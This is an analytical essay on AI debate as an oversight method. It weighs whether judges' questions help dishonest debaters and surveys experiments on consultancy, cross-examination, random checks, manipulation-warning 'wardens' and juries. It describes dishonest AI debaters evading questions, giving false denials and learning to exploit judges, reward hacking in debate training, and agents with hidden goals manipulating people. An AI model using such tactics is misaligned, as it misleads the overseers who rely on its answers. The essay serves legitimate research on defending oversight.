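Both sides learned from the judge's first questions what was unclear. The truthful debater had to explain the ambulance and show that the "fat little Russian" was Pashkov. The debater answered that Pashkov used the ambulance to change places with the colonel, and quoted Pashkov giving his hospital-gown size as "Short and fat".

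The judge asked the dishonest debater for everything between positions 2,021 and 2,123. The debater's opening had quoted lines from both ends of that stretch and skipped the middle, where Pashkov pockets the invoice. Their reply instead quoted a later part of the conversation, about cigars and Siberia. This was probably an evasion, since they quoted most of the requested passage a round later. It is less certain that they were hiding the invoice, because the skipped lines also describe crates and a table.

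After the misreading was corrected, the judge moved to 60 per cent. They named the decisive passage and the proof that would win, and told the truthful debater that they didn't see how buying arms had led to the arrest.

The truthful debater addressed that doubt in the next speech by quoting the passage where Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in the stolen car, and then one where an official describes its discovery. The dishonest debater finally provided the missing passage, which included the theft of the invoice and so supplied the first step in the opponent's argument. That speech used just over 400 of the 750 characters allowed, so the debater had room to dispute the frame-up but didn't try.

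The judge reached 99 per cent confidence and ended the debate after three rounds, so attrition played no obvious part. They gave three reasons: the scapegoat plan seemed to be the story's final twist, the truthful debater's evidence came later in the story, and the opponent had not contested that evidence. They didn't mention the invoice, so the opponent's failure to contest the evidence may have mattered as much as the explanation.

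### What each judge got to see

| Part of the frame-up | Consultancy judge | Debate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pashkov pockets the Cubans' invoice | Saw it, unverified and unexplained | Saw it, quoted by the dishonest debater |
| He expects the authorities to seize part of the order | Did not see it | Did not see it |
| He wants the Cubans to stay in town | Saw an inaccurate version | Did not see it |
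| He leaves the invoice in a stolen car | Did not see it | Saw it |
| The police arrest the Cubans and find arms | Saw it | Saw it |
| The Cubans say a Russian framed them | Did not see it | Saw it |

The consultancy judge had seen the invoice and the arrest, but the only person who could explain how they were connected wanted the judge to believe something else. In the debate, the judge admitted to being confused, and the honest debater had a reason to clear up the confusion. The dishonest debater learned just as much from the judge's questions but used that information poorly.

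The debate judge had good evidence that Pashkov framed the Cubans, but less evidence that he sold them arms for that purpose, since he could have planted the invoice without selling them anything. His wish to keep them in town supplies the missing evidence, but neither debater quoted it. A better dishonest debater might have exploited this by arguing that Pashkov first wanted to make trouble for the Americans and later found another use for the Cubans.

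In a debate between two GPT-4 debaters on the same question, the one defending the wrong answer tried something similar. It admitted that Pashkov had framed the Cubans but said this only "adds another layer" to his strategy. The truthful debater had raised the invoice in its opening statement but struggled to explain why the invoice favoured one motive over the other. The judge stayed at 50 per cent for six rounds, then moved to 65 per cent for the correct answer and stopped, calling the argument "circular at this point".

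## Do questions help the dishonest side more?

In the Pashkov debate, the judge told both sides exactly what would settle the question, and the truthful debater happened to have better passages to quote. The critic's fifth premise is that this was lucky, and that questions usually help the dishonest debater more than they help the truthful debater and the judge combined. A toy model with made-up numbers shows what that depends on.

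### A model with four issues

Suppose the verdict depends on one of four issues, each equally likely, and only the judge knows which. Each debater makes one speech, which can cover only one issue. A debater succeeds if they say something about the decisive issue that the judge accepts.

The truthful debater has good evidence on three of the issues, while the dishonest debater has genuine evidence on only one. The dishonest debater can use only that evidence if the system checks everything, but if nobody checks, it can invent evidence on any issue and the judge can't tell.

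When the judge says nothing, the debaters have to guess which issue to address, and each guesses right a quarter of the time. The truthful debater's extra evidence goes unused. In a second case, the judge can ask about the decisive issue before the speeches.

| Debater | Success without a question | Success after a question | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful, with evidence on three issues | 25% | 75% | 50 points |
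| Dishonest, with checked evidence on one issue | 25% | 25% | None |
| Dishonest and free to invent | 25% | 100% | 75 points |

To turn this into verdicts, suppose that a debater who succeeds alone wins, and that the judge tosses a coin if both succeed or both fail. The truthful debater then wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{T - L}{2}$$

where T and L are the truthful and dishonest debaters' chances of success. Without a question this is 50 per cent. With one, it rises to 75 per cent if the system checks evidence, and falls to 37.5 per cent if the dishonest debater can invent freely. The same question can therefore help either side, depending on whether a false answer can pass.

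If the dishonest debater invents an answer every time, its success rate drops below the truthful debater's 75 per cent once the opponent exposes more than a quarter of the inventions. A more careful liar would use genuine evidence on the one issue where it has some and invent answers only on the other three. The opponent would then have to expose more than a third of the inventions.

That threshold is still fairly low, but to expose an invented claim, the opponent has to notice it and then convince the judge that it is false. An opponent who notices half of the invented claims and convinces the judge in half of those cases exposes only a quarter of them. The opponent also needs a turn to object, and in the interactive debates run by Khan and colleagues, nobody can answer a claim made in the last speech.

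The model overstates the value of a question, because real debaters speak more than once. If each debater in the model has three speeches, the truthful one can cover all three issues on which they have evidence, and succeeds 75 per cent of the time whether or not the judge asks a question. A dishonest debater whose evidence is checked still succeeds 25 per cent of the time. A dishonest debater who can invent evidence can cover three issues without a question and succeed 75 per cent of the time, and a question raises that to 100 per cent.

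The model also assumes a particular split of evidence. If each side had checked evidence on two issues, a question would raise both sides from 25 to 50 per cent in the one-speech version and leave the judge's accuracy unchanged. The model leaves out the judge's misunderstandings, which a question can reveal, as one did when the Pashkov judge overlooked the small arms.

### Taking the verified quotes away

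In an appendix to *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues tested how much checked evidence matters by comparing three versions of debate and consultancy, with GPT-4-Turbo as both expert and judge. In one version the experts could only quote the story, in another they could only argue in their own words, and in the third they could do both.

Judges were less accurate when the experts had only arguments, and Khan and colleagues say this is because it was easier to lie for the wrong answer. Judges were much more accurate with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together, so the experts' own words seem to have helped the dishonest side, even alongside quotes that the judge could trust. The researchers still used both in their main trials because the combination is more natural for human readers and closer to how people use language models.

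This fits the difference between the two dishonest debaters in the toy model. But the test varied what the experts could cite, not whether the judge could ask questions, so it did not test the model's more specific prediction that questions do the most harm where the judge can check the least. Testing that would require running the same debates in four versions, with and without questions and with and without verified quotes.

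A quote checker is useful only if the judge uses its results. The one in this experiment looks for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. With Khan and colleagues' first prompts, the model judge gave quotes marked as unverified as much weight as verified ones. They rewrote the prompt and tested it on 150 questions, and the judge then penalised whichever side had unverified quotes. Human judges may have needed less prompting, since 81 per cent of those who answered the survey said they relied mostly on quotes.

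The checker also can't catch a false denial, because a denial contains no quote to match against the story. A judge's question encourages this kind of answer, so a debate with verified quotes and questions is a little less secure than the checked version of the toy model.

### Persuading someone who asks

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, the economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986) consider a decision-maker who depends on reports from people with a stake in the outcome. These people can leave things out but can't state anything false. The decision-maker can assume that anything left out is as unfavorable to the speaker as possible if they know what the speaker wants and what information the speaker has. Speakers then do better by revealing the facts.

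A judge in consultancy can't reason this way with much confidence, because the judge doesn't know whether any contrary evidence exists. Milgrom and Roberts show that competition can help a less sophisticated decision-maker, because when the speakers' interests conflict strongly enough, one of them always gains by revealing a fact that another left out. This is similar to the argument for debate with verified quotes, and it doesn't depend on the judge asking good questions.

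Glazer and Rubinstein (2012) drop the assumption that speakers can't lie. In *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, a listener announces the rules that an acceptable account must satisfy, and the speaker then gives an account. The speaker is not clever enough to find every convincing lie. How easily they find one depends on their true situation and on how the listener words the rules.

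The critic has a similar worry about questions. A judge who states a standard of proof screens the debaters but also tells a liar what to say. In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, the listener can tell honest speakers from dishonest ones only because some liars fail to work out a suitable lie. A speaker with unlimited ability could always present an account that met the listener's rules. So the more capable the dishonest debater is, the less a judge can rely on the wording of a question and the more the judge needs checked evidence or an opponent. The model has only one speaker, though, so it doesn't show how much protection an opponent would give.

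### The same questions, with and without a judge who asks

The most direct evidence on the fifth premise comes from Khan and colleagues' human trials. They used 47 questions and collected 953 verdicts, about 240 each for static debate, interactive debate and two kinds of consultancy. Judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debate, at about 88 per cent. This surprised the researchers, because a judge who can speak can steer the debate towards whatever they are most unsure about.

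The result is a problem for both critics and defenders of questions. Accuracy should have fallen if questions greatly favoured the dishonest debater, and risen if they were as useful to the judge as they sound.

But the trial could have missed an effect of moderate size. Treating the verdicts as independent, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference between two groups of 240 is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.88 \times 0.12}{240}} \approx 0.058$$

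or about six percentage points either way. Judges were wrong in only 12 per cent of debates, so questions could have removed half of the errors, or added half as many again, without the trial clearly showing it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, the trial needed one of about eight points. The same judges and the same questions appeared in both forms, which could make the real margin somewhat wider or narrower than this.

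Equal accuracy could also mean that questions help both debaters by similar amounts. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that the truthful debater had chosen poor quotes in 67 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong. Often the debater didn't use a line from the story that clearly proved the correct answer or disproved one of the opponent's claims. A well-aimed question should help bring out such a line, but questions could also give dishonest debaters better material. The paper's error analysis combines static and interactive debates, so it can't show whether poor quotes were less common when judges could ask questions. Counting these failures separately for each form would be an easy way to check.

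The debaters' instructions also differed between static and interactive debate. Only the interactive instructions included the advice that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". Both debaters received it, but it gave the one with the wrong answer more freedom to be dishonest. The interactive instructions also told debaters to choose quotes that supported their own answer more than the other one, which may have helped truthful debaters with their most common weakness. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the questions and these instructions, and it isn't clear which side the instructions favoured.

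The judges also had little chance to become good questioners. After the training phase, Khan and colleagues stopped telling them whether their verdicts were correct, so they couldn't learn which questions had worked. (Participants in the experiment by Michael and colleagues saw the right answer after every session.)

The three-speech version of the toy model suggests one reason for the result. A truthful debater with three speeches and a supply of verified quotes may cover most of the important issues without being asked about them. The dishonest debater has less to quote, so can't do much with a question. If so, questions should matter more in a shorter debate or on a subject with many more issues than three speeches can cover.

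*Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* points slightly the other way. It reports that interactive debate was 7.5 per cent less accurate than ordinary debate, and suggests that interaction may help only when the debaters are more highly optimised. A gap of that size is weak evidence unless the samples were large. With 100 debates in each form and accuracy near 88 per cent, chance alone could produce a gap of up to nine points.

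### When a language model asks the questions

Khan and colleagues also ran the comparison without people, on a larger set of 400 questions. GPT-4-Turbo asked the debaters questions, and several models judged the transcripts. Accuracy was lower in interactive debate than in static debate, and none of the judges did better with interaction.

The loss may come from the model that asked the questions rather than from questioning itself, so this result supports the critic less than it first appears to. Answering a weak question uses up part of each debater's 150 words and gives the judge little useful information. Most of the judging models also read answers to another model's questions, so the answers may not have addressed the points they were unsure of. The instructions to the debaters are again a possible cause. The experiment gives a reason not to assume that a model will question debaters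 well, but it doesn't show which debater benefited.

Debate helped these judges considerably even without questions. In static debate, GPT-4-Turbo judged with 75.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 48 per cent when it had no help and 92.5 per cent when it could read the story. By the researchers' measure, debate closed about 60 per cent of the gap between an uninformed judge and an informed one.

In Khan and colleagues' static consultancy, one of the human trials, a model also asked the questions. Their static and interactive consultancies therefore differ in who asks the questions, and neither shows how well a judge would do without any.

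People may have asked better questions. Debate beat consultancy in both the static form (p = 0.001) and the interactive one (p = 0.048). With about 240 verdicts in each group, those values correspond to gaps of very roughly 11 and 7 points. Since debate was equally accurate in both forms, consultancy seems to have been about four points more accurate when a person asked the questions, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

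### Comparisons that test the opponent

Most other experiments compare debate with consultancy, so what they show about the effect of questions depends on who could ask them in each protocol.

| Comparison | Debate accuracy | Consultancy accuracy | Who asks in debate? | Who asks in consultancy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 84% | 74% | The judge | The judge |
| Khan and colleagues, static | 88% | 78% for both forms combined | Nobody | GPT-4-Turbo |
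| Khan and colleagues, interactive | 88% | 78% for both forms combined | The judge | The judge |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | 57.6%, up from 41.3% | 48.8%, down from 51.3% | Nobody | The judge |

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges could ask any question in both debate and consultancy. Debate's ten-point advantage therefore estimates how much an opponent helps a judge who can already ask questions. The opponent also made the process more efficient, since debates were shorter than consultancies and used 61 per cent as much quoted evidence. With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, the researchers found no difference between the protocols.

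These figures count against relying on questions alone. Judges who had unlimited questions but no opposing debater did worse than judges who had both. The figures don't show whether questions helped, hurt or made no difference in the debates, because every judge who had an opposing debater could also ask questions.

The four-point gap between the 84 per cent from these interactive debates and the 88 per cent from Khan and colleagues' static ones also doesn't isolate the effect of letting judges ask questions. The debaters were people in the interactive debates and GPT-4-Turbo in the static ones, and the judges, the questions debated and the number of rounds differed too.

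Two other studies differ in the same way. In Rahman and colleagues' study, human judges could interact with the AI advisers in both protocols, so the comparison also tests the effect of having an opponent. In Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), language-model judges questioned the consultants but only read the debates, so any difference between the protocols could come from the opponent, the questions or both.

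### People who read a debate without asking

The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues has the same complication but shows in more detail how judges changed their minds. The researchers wrote pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as 3D-printed organs and images of black holes. The false statement in each pair followed from a wider misconception, for example that nobody has built a working supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between the two statements before and after a debate or a consultancy. Claude Opus 4.5 played every debater and consultant.

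The 92 people in the debate group read a transcript. The 80 in the consultancy group put questions to the consultant.

| Change of answer | Debate, no questions | Consultancy, with questions |
|---|---|---|
| From wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| From right to wrong | 4.4% | 22.5% |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 to 68 | 57 to 73 |

Judges who questioned a consultant changed their minds more often than judges who read a debate, but the changes went in both directions about equally. Their confidence also rose more, although their accuracy fell slightly, so being able to ask questions seems to have made them feel better informed when they weren't.

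The improvement after the debates was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the change after the consultancies was not. It is fairer to compare the two changes directly, and they differ by about 19 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17, so debate probably had the better effect. The final accuracies were only nine points apart, which is within the margin of error for groups this small, and even the debate group didn't finish far above guessing.

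Judges who began with the wider misconception gained the most from debate. Their accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent, though they were still wrong more often than not. The experiment had no group that could question two opposing debaters, so it can't show whether asking questions would have increased or reduced that gain.

When the same researchers ran both protocols with language models as judges, questioning had an odd effect. They instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the true or the false general belief about each topic.

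| Claude Sonnet 4's assigned belief | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 91% to 93% | 92% to 75% |
| False | 13% to 8% | 11% to 21% |

Questioning a consultant moved the model away from its starting belief, whether or not that belief was true, while reading a debate moved it slightly further towards that belief. When the model was assigned no belief, its accuracy fell from 84 to 77 per cent after consultancy and from 85 to 79 per cent after debate, though the fall after debate was not statistically significant. So the questions made this judge easier to sway but no better at telling which answer was right. Carro and colleagues caution that some of these shifts may reflect confusion, because the instructions asked the model both to keep its assigned perspective and to revise it for good reasons.

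Results varied by model. GPT-5.2, with no assigned belief, improved from 85 to 90 per cent after reading debates. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Questions may also be most useful then, since a judge who already knows the relevant facts has less to ask about.

### Would training change the picture?

The debaters in these experiments were people or models that followed written instructions. Nobody had trained the models to exploit a particular judge. Training could change the result by making a dishonest debater better at answering questions falsely, or the opponent better at exposing false answers. In the toy model, the outcome depends on whether the opponent stays above the threshold of a quarter to a third.

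Khan and colleagues' human trials applied some of this pressure by having a model select among sixteen drafts. In interactive debates, that model could read the judge's messages, so it presumably favoured drafts that answered the judge well. This did not make judges less accurate, but selecting among drafts is weaker pressure than rewarding a model for winning, across thousands of debates.

The debaters and consultants were also handicapped when they had to defend the wrong answer. They often conceded, even when their instructions told them not to. Khan and colleagues attribute this to RLHF training, which inclines such models to be honest. A small change to the wording of the consultant's instructions made it concede on an extra 3 per cent of questions. A model trained to win would soon stop conceding. Judges' questions may therefore have worked better in these trials, which date from late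 2023 and early 2024, than they would against a more capable model with practice at lying.

Training debaters has so far produced both benefits and exploitation. Carro and colleagues describe a 2024 paper by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, whose title states its result. They also describe a 2026 research update by Wells, Velja and colleagues, who trained debaters against a weaker language model as judge. Accuracy on mathematical reasoning rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues don't mention any questions from that judge, so their summary gives no reason to blame questioning for the exploitation.

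*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares debate with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which uses a model's ratings instead of a person's. Debate training led to less reward hacking, meaning less exploitation of flaws in the judge's scoring. The judge could not ask questions in those training runs, yet the critic still learned to exploit the judge's preference for longer text.

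Debaters can learn a judge's weaknesses even if it never asks a question. In training, they learn a little from each verdict about what the judge rewards, and after enough verdicts they may be able to predict its doubts without hearing them. They would then learn less from a question than debaters new to the judge would. The critic's argument is stronger for a human judge whom the debaters have never met, because a question may be their only source of information about that person.

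## Ways to question debaters more safely

A debate protocol can limit what the judge's questions reveal, make them harder to dodge, or have someone other than the judge ask them. In the table, "proposal" marks a remedy that the main debate experiments did not test.

| Remedy | Problem it targets | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the judge's credence | Revealed leanings | In use, but with no direct comparison |
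| Put the same neutral question to both sides | Revealed leanings | In use with AI questioners, but with no direct comparison |
| Fix the questions in advance | Revealed leanings | Proposal |
| Have one person ask and another decide | Revealed leanings | Indirect and unfavourable |
| Argue about one precise claim at a time | Evasion | Informal trials with people |
| Let the opponent flag non-answers | Evasion | Proposal |
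| Question separate copies of a debater | Evasion | Theory and informal trials |
| Require another round | Stopping too soon | Training runs with AI judges |
| Cap the length | Overload | Training runs with AI judges |
| Allow an undecided verdict | Confident mistakes | Reanalysis of human verdicts |
| Use checks with a known error rate | Evasion and fatigue | Theory, with no human trial |
| Add a model that warns of manipulation | Pandering | Human trial outside debate |
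| Use a jury | Errors of a single judge | Human and AI trials without questions |

### Hiding the judge's leaning

Hiding the judge's credence from the debaters probably has the smallest downside of these changes. The judge still records a probability each round, but the debaters can't use it to track who is winning. The judge also has no reason to misreport it, since it can't affect what the debaters write. The truthful debater loses little because the judge can still voice doubts. Khan and colleagues' interactive debates already worked this way.

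A judge can also word a question so that it reveals less about what they think. In the invented story of the pilot who abandons a colony, a judge who thinks she is too brave to have fled could ask both debaters for the passage that best shows her state of mind before she left. The dishonest debater would learn that the pilot's feelings matter to the judge, but not that the judge thinks she is brave. The truthful debater could still quote the passage where she panics underground.

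Neutral questions have two drawbacks. Each debater uses words on a question that may concern only the other side, and misunderstandings may stay hidden. For example, a neutral request for evidence about the arms might not have revealed the Pashkov judge's misreading.

Questions written before the debate reveal nothing about the individual judge. For example, both debaters might always have to quote the passage that best supports the other answer, along with the sentences around it. But whoever writes the questions can't anticipate a judge's misreading, and a debater that meets the same questions in thousands of training debates can prepare for them. Drawing the questions at random from a long list would make preparation harder.

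If one person questions the debaters and another decides the debate, the debaters learn only the questioner's doubts, and the decider's own doubts may never be answered. This may be one reason GPT-4-Turbo's questions didn't help the other models that judged Khan and colleagues' debates. The decider could pass doubts privately to the questioner, who would put a neutral version to both debaters. This is only a proposal, and a careless questioner could distort the doubts.

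### Making a debater commit to a claim

In 2019, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI had people debate in free text. Dishonest debaters evaded questions by ignoring them, calling them unclear or asking new ones to change the subject. Verdicts remained unreliable even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate.

The team therefore gave debates a fixed structure. Each debater states an answer and the smaller claims that support it, without seeing what the other has said. Each then objects to the other's claims. The next round deals with one disputed claim, and the debate keeps narrowing until the dispute is small enough for the judge to rule on. Changing the subject no longer helps, because whoever wins the last dispute wins the debate.

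The team tested this mostly on themselves, using physics puzzles. They wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. The structure dealt with debaters changing the subject but exposed a problem with vague language. A truthful debater has to state an unfamiliar idea exactly in a few hundred characters, while a dishonest one can choose a phrase with two meanings and switch between them.

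Another way to discourage evasion is to let the opponent flag a missing answer. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) uses a similar rule for judging arguments, which treats any major point a debater fails to address as conceded. Applying the rule to a judge's questions would be new. The paper also gives little reason to expect AI judges to apply it reliably, since its panel of AI judges was unanimous in only 38.3 per cent of decisions. The researchers did not use the panel's verdicts for their main findings.

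A dishonest debater can also raise false flags. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) concludes that AI critics need to catch more real flaws without inventing objections, and that judges should check an objection before believing it. A flag could therefore quote both the question and the reply, so that the judge can compare them. The judge could then see whether the reply changed the subject, but not whether a denial was false. The truthful debater would still have to use part of a speech to answer unfair flags.

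### Questioning copies of a debater

To stop debaters from shifting between meanings, the OpenAI team added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater says that three lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. Both statements are true if "between" includes 5, but then adding the two counts includes the number 5 twice.

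1. The system saves a copy of the debater at the moment it makes these claims.
2. The opponent asks the copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy doesn't know which claim the opponent will attack.
3. If the copy says no, the opponent attacks the claim that there are two primes in the upper range, because only 7 is left. If it says yes, the opponent attacks the addition.
4. If the debater later uses a different meaning, the opponent shows the judge the copy's answer.

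The opponent can ask several copies of the debater the same question, and the copies cannot confer. The judge reads only the answers that the opponent chooses to quote, so the questioning adds little to the judge's work. The questions also reveal nothing about which way the judge is leaning, because the judge doesn't ask them.

In theory, if debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be too long for any judge to read. The team also found cross-examination promising in several of their own debates, though these were not a controlled comparison of judge accuracy.

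Questioning copies of a debater can expose a changing story, but not a consistent lie. If the dishonest debater in the pilot example decides to deny that she was ever afraid, every copy can repeat the denial, and the opponent still needs the passage that disproves it. A copy can also refuse to commit to an answer by saying that the question poses a false choice. The opponent can show the judge this refusal, but that only helps if the judge holds it against the debater.

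Cross-examination doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments either, because a copy of the debater can't identify the false step any better than the debater can. Barnes and Christiano found that people could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

Truthful debaters can also contradict themselves, especially on obscure questions. Suppose two copies of a truthful debater agree on 95 per cent of questions, and the opponent asks 20 unrelated ones. The chance of at least one disagreement is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A judge who treated any inconsistency as proof of dishonesty would often rule against the truthful debater. The team also suspected that training might be unstable, because a debater must give answers that its other copies can match but its opponent can't exploit.

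Human debaters can't copy themselves, but a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement could answer in their place. The researchers proposed this but had not tried it when they described it.

### Extra rounds and undecided verdicts

Michael and colleagues' judges stopped after one round in a quarter of the debates they judged wrongly. A compulsory second round would have prolonged those debates, but it might not help every judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an extra reply helped a weakened AI judge but gave the standard judge no advantage in preliminary runs.

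Requiring another round whenever the judge switches sides would let both debaters respond to whatever changed the judge's mind. But if the judge's credence is hidden, the debaters can infer the switch from the extra round. Giving every debate the same number of rounds avoids this signal but makes judges keep reading after they have read enough to decide. A word limit reduces the reading, though it hurts the truthful side when the truth takes longer to explain than the lie.

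Judges could also decline to decide when they are unsure. Carro and colleagues tested what happens if a supervisor keeps only the verdicts that human judges gave with high confidence. Judges who had read a debate were right 61.3 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 75 per cent among verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but these were only 27.6 per cent of the total. By these figures, the discarded verdicts were right about 56 per cent of the time, so a supervisor would lose some useful information along with the mistakes.

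Sending undecided cases to a second judge would give a dishonest debater less reason to stall for a near-tie. It would also give the truthful debater another chance, but it would take more human time.

### Checks with a known chance of catching a lie

Even after asking ten good questions, a judge may not know how much the answers prove. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when a series of questions can put a firm limit on the chance of accepting a false claim. They consider one person questioning one AI expert, with no opponent. They borrow the idea from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a weak verifier tests the claims of a powerful prover.

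Their guarantee has four conditions:

- A false claim has a known minimum chance of failing each check, whatever the expert says.
- The person performs each check correctly with a known minimum probability, even if the expert tries to make the check confusing.
- If the claim is true, an honest expert usually supplies what the check requires.
- The person has time for enough checks.

Questions that merely ask for clarification can help the person choose what to check, but they don't count as evidence.

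Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c the lowest chance that the person performs it correctly. In the worst case, every mistake by the person lets the claim pass. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q)$$

The person keeps an evidence score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/q̄, and the person rejects the claim if any check fails. If they tolerate a chance δ of accepting a false claim, they accept once the score reaches 1/δ. For a false claim, the score cannot rise on average, however the expert adapts, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

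Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with matrices, which are grids of numbers. An expert claims that multiplying matrices A and B gives matrix C. The person picks a random column t of zeros and ones and checks whether A(Bt) equals Ct, instead of repeating the whole multiplication. If the claim is false, the two results differ at least half the time, so q is 1/2.

Suppose the person performs the test correctly about 99 per cent of the time, so that q̄ is about 0.505. A false claim then has up to a 6.5 per cent chance of passing four checks and up to a 3.3 per cent chance of passing five. Each check can also reject a true claim by accident. If the expert gives a usable answer 99 per cent of the time, a true claim has about a 91 per cent chance of passing all five, by the paper's calculation. A person who wants at most 5 per cent false acceptances and 10 per cent false rejections therefore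 needs exactly five checks, since a sixth would reject too many true claims.

In an ordinary conversation, the expert's answers influence the next question, so a dishonest expert could steer the person towards harmless questions. Zhang and colleagues prevent this from breaking the guarantee by making each question a random check with a fixed probability, which the person sets before each round. The person is otherwise free to follow up on suspicious answers. The expert sees the question but not how the person chose it, so the expert can't answer honestly only when being checked at random.

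If λ is the probability of a random check and ρ is its chance of catching a false claim, then

$$q = 1 - \lambda\rho$$

even if the follow-up questions catch nothing. This freedom is expensive. If only half the questions in the matrix example were random, q would rise to 0.75 and the person would need 11 passes instead of 5. A true claim would then survive only about 80 per cent of the time.

The method works badly when one small fact can make a claim false. In the paper's scheduling example, an expert says a conference timetable meets 100 requirements. If the timetable breaks just one, a random check has a 1 per cent chance of testing that requirement. If the person checking is right 90 per cent of the time, it takes 332 passes to reach the 5 per cent limit. If only a fifth of the questions are random, it takes 1,663 passes. Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker.

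A false denial about a story creates the same difficulty. A story of 28,000 characters contains 56 passages of 500 characters. If only one shows the pilot afraid, a judge who requests passages at random, with repeats allowed, would need to see 167 that don't show it to reach the 5 per cent limit, even with perfect reading. Reading all 56 would settle the matter, but an opponent who already knows where the passage is can settle it in one speech.

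Zhang and colleagues have not tested the method with people. Their simulations use language models in both roles but leave out the prescribed checks and the evidence score, so they don't test the guarantee. They do show how much free questioning depends on the questioner's knowledge. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 deliberately defended wrong answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6.1 per cent of them. It accepted 9.1 per cent when Sonnet was also told that it faced a smaller model and had to keep its defence convincing, though chance could explain the difference.

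When Sonnet answered normally on the harder Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32 per cent of Sonnet's wrong first answers without a change, but only 25 per cent of its correct ones. Haiku may have known too little to tell which answers needed checking.

### A third model that warns the judge

Wachowiak and colleagues gave half their participants a "warden", a second model that warned them about manipulation. After each message from the AI agent, the warden could send the participant private advice or stay silent. It could not block the agent's messages or see its private reasoning. The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the agent was the stronger Gemini 3 Flash.

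The warden cut the success rate of agents with hidden goals from 65.4 to 30.4 per cent. The reduction was 45 percentage points for the investment decision, 39 for file access, 38 for the board pitch and 19 for hiring, where the result was not statistically significant.

The warnings also discouraged participants from taking good advice. With a warden, participants followed an honest agent's sound recommendation 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, the warden often flagged ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths as an attempt to steer the participant. If a bad decision is equally harmful whether the agent was manipulative or honest, these figures imply that the warden helps overall only when more than about one agent in five is manipulative.

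In simulations with AI models as the targets, wardens reduced manipulation from 34.7 to 12.3 per cent but also made honest agents 14.8 points less successful. A warden no more capable than its target still reduced manipulation to 13.5 per cent, while one as capable as the manipulator reduced it to 10.8 per cent. Telling the target to be sceptical worked almost as well as some wardens.

These results may not carry over to debate. In one-to-one persuasion, the warden is the only participant with a reason to object. In a debate, the opponent already has a reason to object and may know more than the warden. Both debaters openly try to persuade the judge, so a warden that reacts to persuasion will warn about both, and a mistaken warning about the truthful debater helps the dishonest one.

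A warden that reads only the transcript would also miss false denials. Letting it read the hidden story would make it more like a third expert than a monitor. A useful trial would add a warden to only some debates and count how often it warned the judge about each side.

### Using more than one judge

A jury can correct one judge's mistakes if its members make different ones. If three judges are each right 60 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. A majority of seven such judges would be right about 71 per cent of the time. But if each is right only 45 per cent of the time, a majority of three does worse, at about 43 per cent.

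Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) showed that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued on theoretical grounds that diverse juries may reduce this risk, according to Carro and colleagues. Carro and colleagues tested the idea with people and with language models, but neither could question the debaters.

| Group of judges | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after discussion |
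|---|---|---|---|
| People, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | No discussion |
| People, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | No discussion |
| People who discussed the debate together | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People who discussed it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The two voting results were calculated from judgments that had already been collected. Weighted voting scored about eight points higher than individual judges, but the samples were so small that the difference could easily be chance. Discussing the debate together added almost nothing for groups of people. If that holds more widely, jurors could vote independently and save the time spent on discussion.

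AI juries did worse. Voting by three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not significantly improve accuracy, and neither did increasing the jury to seven. Forcing the three copies to agree reduced accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent, and copies in the minority gave up correct views more often than they corrected wrong ones.

Discussion raised the accuracy of a mixed jury of seven from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The judges came from five different models and had different invented personalities, so we can't tell from this experiment which kind of variety mattered.

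Different AI models often make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tests whether models can recognise correct answers, the best jury of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. That paper's variance formula implies that nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.44 are worth about two independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that established ways of combining votes can't remove this problem.

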